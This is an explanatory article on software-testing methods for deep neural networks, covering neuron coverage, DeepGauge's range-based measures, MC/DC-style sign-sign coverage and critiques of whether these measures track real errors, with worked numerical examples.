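# Software-engineering test methods for deep neural networks and their critics

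## What a software test is, and what a trained network is

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking the outputs, to try to find defects before users do. A deep neural network, the kind of model behind image recognition, speech recognition and today's chatbots, is also software, but a training procedure derives its rules from examples instead of a programmer writing them. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) adapted several established testing methods to trained networks, and a large literature followed. Critics later disputed whether the new measures track anything useful, whether the generated inputs are fair tests, and whether the errors that the tools find are new.

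### Faults, failures and coverage

A tester runs a program on a set of inputs, the *test suite*, and looks for wrong outputs. A wrong output is a *failure*, and the defect that causes it is a *fault*. According to ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the basis of an international entry-level certificate for testers, a person makes a mistake, the mistake leaves a fault in the code, and the fault may produce a failure when the program runs. Some faults cause a failure every time the program executes them, some do so only in particular circumstances, and a few never do.

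Pei and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with a bug that only one input triggers, the hexadecimal number 0xdeadbeef (3,735,928,559 in decimal). Here is a small program of that kind, which ought to double any 32-bit whole number:

```
def double(x):
    y = 2 * x
    if x == 0xdeadbeef:
        y = y + 1
    return y
```

The fault is the line `y = y + 1`. A tester who picks inputs at random has one chance in 4,294,967,296 of hitting it on each try. Even with a million random tests, the chance of seeing the failure is only about one in 4,300.

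*Code coverage* shows the tester which parts of the program no test has reached. *Statement coverage* is the share of executable statements that the suite runs. The input 5 runs three of the four statements in the function's body, or 75%, and misses the faulty line. *Branch coverage* is the share of control transfers that the suite takes. If we count only the two outcomes of the `if`, the input 5 takes one of them, or 50%. A suite containing only 0xdeadbeef runs all four statements but takes one outcome, so it has 100% statement coverage and 50% branch coverage. A suite with both inputs has 100% of each. Full branch coverage guarantees full statement coverage, but the reverse does not hold.

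A rule such as "run every branch" is an *adequacy criterion*. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) distinguishes two ways of using one. As a stopping rule, it is a function C(p, s, t) that takes a program p, a specification s and a test suite t, and returns true if the testing is enough and false if it is not. As a measurement, it returns a number between 0 and 1. A tester can turn the measurement into a stopping rule by setting a threshold, such as 80% branch coverage.

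Full coverage does not make a program correct. A test with `x = 5` fully covers the line `return 100 / x`, but the line still crashes when `x` is 0. If the programmer forgot to implement a requirement, covering the existing code may never reveal the omission. In the 1970s John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart asked for criteria strong enough that a program passing an adequate test suite would have no errors. Other researchers soon showed that no computable criterion meets their conditions, and researchers settled for practical approximations. In 1997 Zhu and colleagues judged that it was still unclear how closely those approximations track correctness.

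Coverage also doesn't measure whether the outputs are right. A tester could run `double` on 0xdeadbeef and record full statement coverage without noticing that the answer is wrong.

### The oracle problem

A test needs some way to decide whether each output is right, which testers call the *oracle*. An oracle for `double` only has to compute x + x and compare, but oracles for most software are harder to build. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) define the problem as telling the correct behaviour for a given input from potentially incorrect behaviour, and note that without an automated oracle a human has to judge. Generating a million inputs takes little effort, but judging the outputs by hand can take more work than writing the program did.

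In 1982, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described some programs as "non-testable" because they have no practical oracle. Either nobody knows the right answer, or working it out independently would take too much effort. A simulation written to compute an unknown quantity is one example. One partial remedy is the pseudo-oracle, where testers run other programs written for the same task on the same input and treat disagreement as a warning. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022) point out in *Software Testing for Machine Learning* that this can fail because separately written programs can share the same mistake.

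An image classifier is non-testable in much this sense. No specification lists the arrangements of pixels that make up a car, so the usual oracle is a person who labels the picture. Looking is not always enough, even for an expert. Pei and colleagues gave the example of malware detection, where a security professional would struggle to tell whether a file is malicious without running it in a monitored environment.

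### Neurons, weights and gradients

A *neuron* in a network is a small calculation that multiplies each number it receives by a *weight*, adds the results, usually adds a constant, and passes the sum through an *activation function*. A common choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, keeps a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The function's output is the neuron's *activation*. Neurons form *layers*, each feeding the next. An input layer holds the data, one or more hidden layers follow, and an output layer gives the answer. Pei and colleagues count 268 neurons in LeNet-5, an early network for reading handwritten digits, and 94,059 in ResNet50, a classifier of photographs.

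A toy network is enough to show the arithmetic. It takes two pixel brightnesses, x₁ and x₂, between 0 and 1. It has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 3x₂)

The output is y = h₁ − h₂, where a positive y means "car" and a negative y means "face". For the input (0.6, 0.4), the activations are h₁ = 0.8 and h₂ = 0.6, so y = 0.2 and the network classifies the input as "car".

*Training* sets the weights. The developer supplies inputs with correct labels and a loss function, which is larger the worse the outputs match the labels. The *gradient* of the loss lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and the training program repeatedly moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose the correct label for (0.6, 0.4) is "face", so that y should fall, and the loss is y. The weight 2, on the connection from x₁ to h₁, affects y at a rate of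 x₁ = 0.6. With a step size of 0.1, the weight falls by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, from 2 to 1.94, which lowers the output from 0.2 to 0.164. A real training run adjusts millions of weights this way over many thousands of steps.

The same calculus applies to the input. With the weights fixed at their original values, y equals 3x₁ − 4x₂ as long as both hidden neurons stay above zero, so the *gradient with respect to the input* is (3, −4). Brightening the first pixel raises the output, and brightening the second by the same amount lowers it more. Nearly every tool for generating tests from a network's internals depends on this gradient. Pei and colleagues explained that training treats the input as constant and the weights as variable, while their search for test inputs treats the weights as constant and the input as variable.

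### Two meanings of "test"

Machine-learning researchers were testing models long before software engineers took an interest, but they meant something different by "testing". They split their labelled data at random, train on one part, often tune their settings on another, and keep a *held-out test set* that they never use for training. *Accuracy* is the share of that set the model labels correctly. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. The LeNet-5 network that Pei and colleagues trained on it scored 98.96%, mislabelling 104 of the test images.

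Marijan and Gotlieb traced the difference to purpose: machine-learning researchers test in order to estimate and improve a model's predictive accuracy, while software testers evaluate how a whole system behaves on a range of qualities. Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts*, matched the two vocabularies term by term. The main contrasts are these:

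| | Software testing | Held-out evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Test case | An input and its expected output, chosen to exercise something in particular | A labelled data point, usually from a representative sample |
| When to stop | When the suite meets an adequacy criterion | When the data run out |
| Result | Pass or fail for each case | One aggregate figure, such as accuracy |
| After a bad result | Locate the fault, correct it, run the test again | Build a new model and collect a new test set |

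The last row matters because a programmer can keep a failed test and rerun it after the repair, whereas a data scientist who did the same would be building the new model with knowledge of the test data, and the next accuracy figure would overstate the model's accuracy. Jöckel and colleagues also hold that a trained model has nothing equivalent to a fault that one could localise and fix on its own. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018), in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*, do describe faults, but locate them across the data, the model and the code that implements each, which makes any single fault hard to find.

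Held-out accuracy is a sound estimate of average performance on data like the training data, but a poor measure of performance on rare inputs. If a kind of input turns up once in 10,000, a random test set of 10,000 contains one such input on average, and about 37% of such sets contain none. A network that always gets this kind of input wrong loses a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy on a set with one such input, and nothing on a set with none. *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues, 2021) adds that accuracy weighs all mistakes equally. Mistaking a cat for a dog counts the same as mistaking a person for an animal, and a missed stop sign counts the same whether or not a pedestrian is nearby. A system with 99% accuracy can therefore have severe weaknesses among its 1% of errors.

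### Adversarial examples

By 2017 researchers already knew one way to find such weaknesses, which was to construct *adversarial examples*. These are inputs altered slightly and deliberately so that a network gets them wrong. The toy network has one near (0.6, 0.4). The gradient there is (3, −4), so the quickest way to lower the output is to darken the first pixel and brighten the second. Moving each by 0.03 gives (0.57, 0.43), where the output is −0.01 and the answer changes to "face". Brightening both pixels by 0.03 instead gives an output of 0.17, which is still "car". The effect grows with the number of pixels. If the output changed at a rate of 1 for each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels, shifts of 0.03 in the right directions would change it by more than 23.

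Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r, measured by its length ‖r‖₂, that makes the network assign l to x + r while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The exact solution is generally too hard to compute, so they used an approximate gradient-based search, which succeeded for every network and sample they tried. One small MNIST network had a test error of 1.64%, but changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, about 15 grey levels out of 255, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused no errors in the same network. Many of the altered images also caused errors in other networks, including some trained on entirely different data.

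Adversarial examples were discovered at different times for different kinds of model. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) objected to the habit of starting the history with deep networks. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, had shown that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a linear filter while leaving the message readable. Szegedy and colleagues are still credited with the discovery for deep networks, including in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

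Adversarial examples also changed how researchers could interpret a high test score. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took these examples as a sign that classifiers with excellent accuracy on held-out data had not learned the concepts that determine the correct label.

### Why the methods looked transferable in 2017

Szegedy and colleagues had described adversarial examples as low-probability pockets that random sampling around an image will hardly ever find. This must have looked familiar to software engineers, since the description also fits a bug triggered only by the input 0xdeadbeef. Pei and colleagues also pointed to two accidents, which they attributed to cases missing from the companies' test sets. A Google self-driving car had hit a bus that its software predicted would yield, and a Tesla on Autopilot had hit a white trailer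 against a bright sky. They did not consider searching for adversarial examples a general solution, because the changes have to stay tiny unless a person checks that the label still applies.

The obvious tool, code coverage, turned out to be useless. In Python the toy network comes to three lines:

```
h = relu(W1 @ x)
y = W2 @ h
return y
```

The symbol `@` multiplies the weights by the inputs. Every input runs every line, because the information that distinguishes a car from a face is in the numbers stored in `W1` and `W2`. When Pei and colleagues measured code coverage on fifteen real networks, one randomly picked input executed 100% of the Python code for most of them, and ten inputs did so for all fifteen.

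They proposed counting neurons the way a tester counts statements. A statement transforms the results of earlier statements and passes on the result, and a neuron does the same with activations. A neuron at zero has no influence on the neurons after it, much like a line that never ran. On this view, an ordinary test set leaves unusual combinations of activations unexplored. A network might mistake a clown's face for a car because its "nose" and "red" neurons are both strongly active, and the error would go unnoticed until the network was given a picture of a clown. They therefore defined *neuron coverage* as the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one test input.

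The comparison assumes that single neurons are meaningful units, as single statements are, but there was already evidence against that. Pei and colleagues themselves cautioned that one cannot always match a neuron to a particular feature. Four years earlier, Szegedy and colleagues had collected the images that most strongly activated individual neurons, done the same for random combinations of neurons, and found both sets equally easy to interpret.

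## Neuron coverage

### The definition

Neuron coverage, the share of neurons that a test suite activates, can be written as a formula. Let N be the set of neurons, T the test suite, t the threshold and out(n, x) the activation of neuron n on input x. Then

NCov(T, t) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|

where the vertical bars mean "the number of items in".

The formula that Pei and colleagues printed has "for all" in place of "for at least one". This is a slip, because their account of the experiments uses "for at least one". Anyone who programmed the measure from the printed formula would get a coverage score that adding tests could lower but never raise. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues repeated the misprint three years later in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020).

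Activations in one layer may run from 0 to 1 and in another from 0 to 50, so the same threshold could be trivial in one layer and out of reach in the other. For networks like this, Pei and colleagues rescaled the activations before applying the threshold, one layer and one input at a time:

rescaled activation = (activation − layer minimum) / (layer maximum − layer minimum)

The most active neuron in the layer then always gets 1 and the least active always gets 0.

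Harel-Canada and colleagues illustrated the arithmetic with a network of five hidden neurons and one output neuron. Suppose that such a network produces these activations on two inputs:

| Neuron | First input | Rescaled | Second input | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Hidden 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
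| Output | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The output neuron is the only one in its layer, so the rescaling formula would divide zero by zero, and its activation is left unscaled. On the first input, hidden neurons 3, 4 and 5 and the output neuron exceed a threshold of 0, so coverage is 4/6, or 67%. At a threshold of 0.75, only hidden neuron 5 counts, so coverage is 1/6, or 17%. Adding the second input raises coverage to 5/6 at threshold 0 and 3/6 at threshold 0.75. The misprinted formula would instead lower coverage at threshold 0 from 4/6 to 2/6, because only hidden neuron 4 and the output neuron are above zero on both inputs.

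Coverage also depends on which neurons are counted. Pei and colleagues counted 1,560 neurons in DAVE-2, an Nvidia network that steers a car from camera images, while Harel-Canada and colleagues counted 82,669. The gap almost certainly comes from the convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the whole image. A tester can count each filter as one neuron or count its output at each position as a separate neuron. Pei and colleagues also excluded some layers when they timed how long their tool took to reach 100% coverage, because certain neurons in those layers were very hard to activate.

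### The argument for it

The case for neuron coverage has four steps:

1. Each neuron stands for a rule that the network has learned.
2. An input that activates the neuron exercises the rule.
3. Some errors lie in rules that ordinary tests never exercise.
4. A test suite that activates more neurons will therefore find more errors.

Pei and colleagues supported the idea that neurons stand for rules by citing interpretability research suggesting that each neuron tends to extract its own feature without collaborating with others. They linked activating a neuron to exercising its rule by comparing an inactive neuron to a line of code that never ran, adding that a neuron's influence on later layers shrinks as its output falls. They were more careful about the conclusion, writing that high coverage alone might not produce many errors. Their tool, also called DeepXplore, therefore combines coverage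 with a search for inputs on which several networks disagree.

Their own clown example fits the argument badly, because the error depends on two neurons, "nose" and "red", being active together, and neuron coverage counts each neuron separately. A photograph of a face activates "nose" and a photograph of a red car activates "red", so a test suite with those two pictures covers both neurons without testing the combination that causes the error.

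### The evidence from DeepXplore

Ten random inputs executed all the code of the fifteen networks that Pei and colleagues tested. With a threshold of 0.75, ten inputs covered between 0.3% (ResNet50) and 33.1% (LeNet-4) of the neurons. Even the full set of 10,000 MNIST test images covered only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three digit-recognition networks. So neuron coverage can distinguish a small test suite from a large one, which code coverage can't do for a network. But many arbitrary counts would do the same, such as the share of pixel positions that are bright in at least one image, so neuron coverage also has to track errors to be useful.

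In the DeepXplore experiment, the ordinary test set for the networks that detect malicious PDF files already reached 100% neuron coverage. By altering 2,000 files from that test set, DeepXplore still found between 789 and 1,253 disagreements for each of the three detectors. If those disagreements reflect real errors, as Pei and colleagues assumed, the test set missed them even though it had activated every neuron.

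In a second experiment, Pei and colleagues tested whether different kinds of input activate different neurons by running LeNet-5 on 100 pairs of digits with the same label and 100 pairs with different labels. Each image activated about 84 of the 268 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, compared with 45.9 for two different digits. Two different digits together therefore cover about 121 neurons, while two images of the same digit cover about 94.

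This is good evidence that the set of active neurons carries information about the class, but weak evidence that each neuron holds a separate rule. A network that separates 4s from 8s has to respond differently to them somewhere, whether each feature is in one neuron or spread over fifty. Different digits also share far more active neurons than the 26 or so expected if two sets of 84 were picked at random from 268. The experiment did not look at errors, for instance whether a misread 8 activates neurons that a correctly read 8 does not.

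In a third experiment, Pei and colleagues generated test inputs from 2,000 MNIST images, with and without a reward for activating new neurons. They did this three times, with a threshold of 0.25:

| Run | Neuron coverage | Average pixel distance from the original image | Disagreements found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 237.9 → 283.3 | 871 → 776 |
| 2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 194.6 → 253.2 | 789 → 680 |
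| 3 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 170.8 → 182.7 | 734 → 658 |

The reward raised the distance by between 7% and 30% and cut the number of disagreements by between 10% and 14%. Pei and colleagues called the distance "diversity" and thought the trade worthwhile because, they argued, many disagreements are near-copies with a single cause. They may be right, since anyone can inflate the count by making tiny changes to an input that already produces a disagreement. But they did not group the disagreements by cause, so we can't tell from the table.

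The measure of diversity is also poor. It adds up the pixel differences between each generated image and its original, and does not compare the generated images with one another. In this experiment the tool could only brighten or darken a whole picture, so a larger distance means a larger change in brightness, which is hardly a new kind of test. Coverage rose by little more than one percentage point, and the extra distance could have come from adding any second goal that kept changing the image. A control run with an arbitrary second goal would have helped to settle this.

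None of the three experiments tested whether suites with higher coverage find more failures, a question that later studies took up directly.

### One neuron, several features

Interpretability researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated features. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found a clear case in a ResNet-50 trained on photographs, the same design that Pei and colleagues tested. Channel 1660, the output of a single filter, responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. Pictures of clocks and cauliflowers activate it largely through different channels in the previous layer, so Hesse and colleagues could split it into two channels, one for each, without changing the network's output.

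A test suite that includes a cauliflower but no clocks covers this channel without testing its response to clocks. Other channels also respond to multiple concepts, but not all do. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025), a study of image-classifier channels, most of the polysemantic channels that could be separated into concepts had two or three concepts. Another channel in the same layer responded consistently to dog faces.

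### One feature, several neurons

Conversely, a feature can be spread over many neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the network has learned three features: "wheel" activates the first neuron, "nose" activates the second, and "red" weakly activates both. A test suite with only a black car and a pale face covers both neurons without testing "red". Representing more features than there are neurons is called *superposition*.

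Researchers have not settled how common superposition is. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats it only as a hypothesis about large language models. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that neurons can be polysemantic even when there is room for every feature, if the features do not line up with individual neurons. The objection to neuron coverage holds with or without superposition, because it requires only that features and neurons do not match one to one, as Szegedy and colleagues suspected in 2013.

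Recent work on language models has strengthened the case for using neurons as units of analysis. Many researchers had replaced them with features learned by auxiliary networks called sparse autoencoders. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model, makes a verb agree with its subject. They found that neurons gave as compact an account as the learned features did, though it still took between 100 and 200 neurons to explain this one rule of grammar.

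Some rules need far fewer neurons. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons, each in a different layer of the same model, that make the model more likely to predict a word starting with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them did almost no damage, but removing several disrupted the prediction. Neuron coverage would count this rule six times. Such small groups were the exception. Groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for at least one layer's contribution on only 10.3% of new prompts, though Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that their search may have missed some groups.

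These results come from language models, and image classifiers from 2017 may be organised differently. Still, the results make it hard to defend the idea that each neuron holds one rule, even though neurons are more meaningful than critics had come to believe.

### Where to put the threshold

Unlike a program statement, which either runs or does not, a neuron has a range of activation values, so the tester has to choose a threshold above which it counts as activated. Pei and colleagues used thresholds of 0, 0.25 and 0.75 in different experiments, and Harel-Canada and colleagues described the choice as an open issue in the early research.

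In *DeepGauge*, which proposed alternative measures, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) made two complaints about neuron coverage. First, neurons differ greatly in their usual range. If a neuron's output is always small and barely varies, no test can cover it once the threshold is slightly higher than that output. Second, the rescaling uses a different minimum and maximum for every input. In the table of six neurons, hidden neuron 4's activation of 2 on the first input becomes 0.5 and misses the threshold of 0.75, while its weaker activation of 0.8 on the second input stays at 0.8 and passes.

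A single cut-off also discards information about which concept is present. If one concept typically produces an activation of 1 and another an activation of 3, a threshold of 0.5 counts the neuron as activated in both cases. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, studied language models on texts sorted by topic or sentiment and found that different concepts tend to occupy different ranges of the same neuron's activation. In GPT-2, they took the 30% of neurons most active for each of two classes of film review. More than 60% of the neurons selected for one class were also selected for the other, compared with about 30% expected by chance.

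Some evidence supports a high threshold. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that neurons in language models are polysemantic over their full range, but their strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as learned features. A high threshold would then count mostly activations with a clear meaning. But the comparison between uncovered neurons and unexecuted code would no longer hold, because it requires an activation of exactly zero. With a threshold of 0.75, a neuron at 0.7 counts as untested, even though it may have helped determine the answer.

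## Finer counts of neuron activity

A small part of a test set can be enough to produce high neuron coverage. Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), trained ten small networks to read MNIST digits and ran only the test images of the digit 0 through them. Neuron coverage passed 90% on all ten networks. Usman, Sun and colleagues, in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), found that a tenth of the MNIST test set was enough to reach maximum neuron coverage on a LeNet-5 network. Researchers therefore looked for measures that are harder to satisfy, either by dividing up each neuron's range of activation or by counting combinations of neurons.

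### Ranges, boundaries and top neurons

In DeepGauge, Ma and colleagues replaced the single threshold with a separate range for each neuron. They ran the training set through the network and recorded each neuron's lowest and highest activation. They called the range between them the neuron's major function region, and everything outside it the corner-case region. Unlike DeepXplore's rescaling, this range is the same for every input.

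Three of their measures use these ranges:

- *k-multisection neuron coverage* divides each neuron's range into k equal sections. It is the share of all sections, across all neurons, that at least one test reaches.
- *Neuron boundary coverage* gives each neuron two corner regions, one below its range and one above. It is the share of these regions that at least one test reaches.
- *Strong neuron activation coverage* counts only the upper corner regions. It is the share of neurons that at least one test pushes above their range.

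Take one neuron whose activations on the training data ran from 0 to 10, and divide that range into five sections. Four tests produce these activations:

| Activation | Where it falls |
|---|---|
| 1 | Section 1 (0 to 2) |
| 3 | Section 2 (2 to 4) |
| 9 | Section 5 (8 to 10) |
| 12 | Above the range |

The tests reach three of the five sections, so multisection coverage is 3/5, or 60%. They reach one of the two corner regions, so boundary coverage is 1/2, or 50%. They reach the only upper corner region, so strong activation coverage is 1/1, or 100%. Under neuron coverage with a threshold of 0, this neuron would have been covered after the first test, and the other three tests would not have changed the result.

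A ReLU neuron's activation can never fall below 0, so its boundary coverage can never exceed 50%. Ma and colleagues suspected that this was why they usually measured higher strong activation coverage than boundary coverage. Boundaries are also fragile, because a single odd training image can set one. When Ma and colleagues moved every boundary outwards by one standard deviation of the neuron's activation, boundary coverage of LeNet-5 on the MNIST test set fell from 8.6% to 1.1%.

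*Top-k neuron coverage* compares neurons within a layer instead of using the ranges. It is the share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer on at least one test. In the six-neuron network from the neuron coverage example, hidden neuron 5 is the most active on the first input and hidden neuron 1 on the second. The output neuron always counts because it is alone in its layer, so top-1 coverage is 3/6, or 50%. With k = 2, hidden neuron 4 also counts, and coverage is 4/6, or 67%.

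Ma and colleagues also counted *top-k patterns*, the different combinations of top neurons across all the layers. On large networks, this count is close to the number of images. A set of 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 patterns on ResNet-50, even with k = 1.

### A rule from aviation

All of these measures except the patterns cover one neuron at a time. Sun and colleagues wanted to capture how neurons in one layer affect neurons in the next, and based their approach on modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. The aviation software standard DO-178C uses it for the most critical code.

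Suppose a program acts when "(a or b) and c" is true. These four tests satisfy MC/DC:

| Test | a | b | c | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 give every condition both values and the decision both outcomes. But all three conditions change between them, so nobody can tell which one changed the decision. The decision also changes within three pairs of tests that differ in only one condition: tests 2 and 3 (a), tests 3 and 4 (b), and tests 1 and 4 (c).

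For a network, Sun and colleagues treat a neuron as the decision and the neurons in the layer before it as the conditions. A neuron's sign is positive if its weighted sum, before the ReLU, is zero or more, and negative otherwise. Two inputs give *sign-sign coverage* of a pair of neurons in adjacent layers if

1. the sign of the condition neuron changes between the two inputs,
2. no other neuron in the condition neuron's layer changes sign, and
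3. the sign of the decision neuron changes.

Coverage is the share of pairs for which the test suite contains two such inputs.

One of their examples has condition neurons n₁, n₂ and n₃ and a decision neuron m, which computes 2n₁ − 7n₂ + n₃ from their activations. The table gives the sums before the ReLU, which turns the negative ones into zero:

| Input | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
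| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 |
| Sign changes? | yes | no | no | yes |

The two inputs cover the pair (n₁, m). Sun and colleagues read this as evidence that n₁ independently affects m, but the arithmetic doesn't support that. Although n₂ keeps its sign, its activation rises from 0 to 2, which lowers m by 14. If n₂ alone had changed, m would have been −13.2. If n₁ alone had changed, m would have been 0, which still counts as positive. In MC/DC the other conditions stay fixed because a true-or-false condition has only its truth value, whereas a neuron's activation can change a great deal without changing sign.

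Sun and colleagues added three variants that replace the change of sign with a large change of value in the condition neuron, the decision neuron or both. The tester must define "large". In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required a decision neuron's value to at least double in one variant and grow at least fivefold in another, and they acknowledged that they chose these thresholds empirically.

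The work grows with the number of pairs. Two adjacent layers of 100 neurons each form 10,000 pairs, and two layers of 1,000 form a million. VGG16, an image classifier, has two adjacent layers of 4,096 neurons each, which form 16.8 million pairs.

The tester also has to find two suitable inputs for each pair. Once each ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network reduces to linear equations, and a solver can search for the nearest second input with the required signs. On networks with fewer than 400 hidden neurons, each solver call took 0.5 to 1 second. Even at one second per pair, those two layers of VGG16 would take 194 days.

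Sun and colleagues found that testing only the ten largest weights into each decision neuron gave similar results on small networks. For VGG16, they replaced the solver with a gradient search, used groups of neurons as conditions, and sampled 2,000 pairs. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, left the criterion out of their main comparison of coverage measures because it took too long to compute.

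Sign-sign coverage has the advantage of being much harder to satisfy. Sun and colleagues added the MNIST digits to the test suite one at a time and found that coverage rose steadily, which they took as evidence that it tracks the variety of the tests. But each new digit also added about a thousand images, and the number of possible pairs of images grows with the square of the suite's size. When Usman and colleagues held the suite at 800 images and used groups of neurons, sign-sign coverage was 0% whether the suite contained one digit or all ten.

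### Paths through the network

In *NPC*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) tried to recover something like a program's control flow, the route an input takes through the code. A network has no such route, since every input passes through every neuron, so they used layer-wise relevance propagation. This technique divides the predicted class's score among the neurons of each layer, working backwards from the output. They then took the neurons with the largest shares until these accounted for a set fraction of the score, and called them the input's "critical decision path".

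Xie and colleagues then grouped the training images of each class by the similarity of their paths and merged the paths in each group into one typical path. They measured how much a new input's path overlaps with the typical ones in each layer. If the input's path uses neurons 1, 2 and 3 in some layer and the typical path uses 2, 3 and 4, they share two neurons out of four, an overlap of 0.5. *Neuron path coverage* divides the overlap scale from 0 to 1 into intervals and counts how many the test suite reaches. A second version compares the activations along the path instead of which neurons are on it.

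Switching off the neurons on an input's path changed the prediction in 98.9% of cases on average, which is good evidence that those neurons matter to the answer. The comparison with control flow is weaker, because the tester constructs the path afterwards by ranking neurons, and the path changes with the fraction of the score the tester chooses.

### How Ma and colleagues justified DeepGauge

Ma and colleagues measured coverage on the 10,000 MNIST test images, generated 10,000 adversarial examples from them, and measured again on all 20,000 together. They did this with four methods of generating adversarial examples. For the larger photograph classifiers they used 5,000 images and three methods. The table shows the results for one network of each kind, with the range across methods:

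| Coverage (%) | LeNet-5, original images | With adversarial examples | ResNet-50, original images | With adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 sections | 68.5 | 71.2–73.8 | 43.0 | 47.4–47.8 |
| 10,000 sections | 37.2 | 46.0–48.8 | 22.8 | 29.3–29.6 |
| Boundary | 8.6 | 9.1–13.4 | 4.1 | 4.7–11.5 |
| Strong activation | 14.9 | 14.9–23.5 | 4.7 | 5.4–13.1 |
| Top-1 | 49.3 | 51.9–53.7 | 26.8 | 29.1–30.3 |

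Neuron coverage hardly changed on the same images. Ma and colleagues reasoned that because adversarial examples reveal defects and adding them raised the new measures, raising those measures could help find defects. They added that, as in ordinary software testing, higher coverage does not necessarily mean new defects.

The experiment was almost certain to come out as it did, because measures built on thresholds or sections can never fall when a tester adds tests, as Kim, Humbatova and colleagues explain in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026). The enlarged suites were also twice the size of the originals. Chen and colleagues ran the missing control on ResNet-20, a classifier of small colour photographs. With 5,000 test images, 1,000-section coverage was 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised it to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 ordinary images raised it to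 64.50%.

A rough calculation suggests that strong activation coverage also depends on the size of the test suite. If MNIST's 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images come from the same source, a neuron's highest activation is equally likely to occur on any of the 70,000. About one neuron in seven, or 14%, should then exceed its training range on the ordinary test set. Ma and colleagues measured 13.5% on LeNet-4 and 14.9% on LeNet-5, but 38.5% on LeNet-1, which has only 52 neurons. Adding another 10,000 ordinary images should raise the figure to about 25%. Seven of the eight suites with adversarial examples for LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 stayed below that level.

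Usman and colleagues made a fairer comparison by keeping the suite at 1,000 images and replacing up to 10% of them with adversarial examples. Multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage still rose, while neuron coverage stayed flat at three of its four thresholds. So these measures respond to something in adversarial examples besides their number. But the adversarial examples came from the fast gradient sign method, which here shifted every pixel by 30% of the full brightness range. Chen and colleagues found that this method's images reach the corner regions more easily than those of other methods because it does not minimize the change.

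A coverage measure can respond to unusual activations without being good at finding errors. An overexposed photograph may push many neurons above their range and still get the right label, while a misread digit may add no coverage because every neuron stays within sections that earlier tests have already reached. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) makes the related objection that a link between coverage and adversarial inputs, which are often unrealistic, does not imply a link between coverage and failures on natural inputs.

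DeepGauge reports some failures that barely raise coverage. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change to an image that will fool a network. Adding 5,000 of its images to the test suite for VGG-19, another photograph classifier, raised boundary coverage from 2.8% to 2.9% and strong activation coverage from 4.6% to 4.7%. A tester who kept only the inputs that raised either measure would have discarded nearly all of these images.

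## Measures of surprise and of spread

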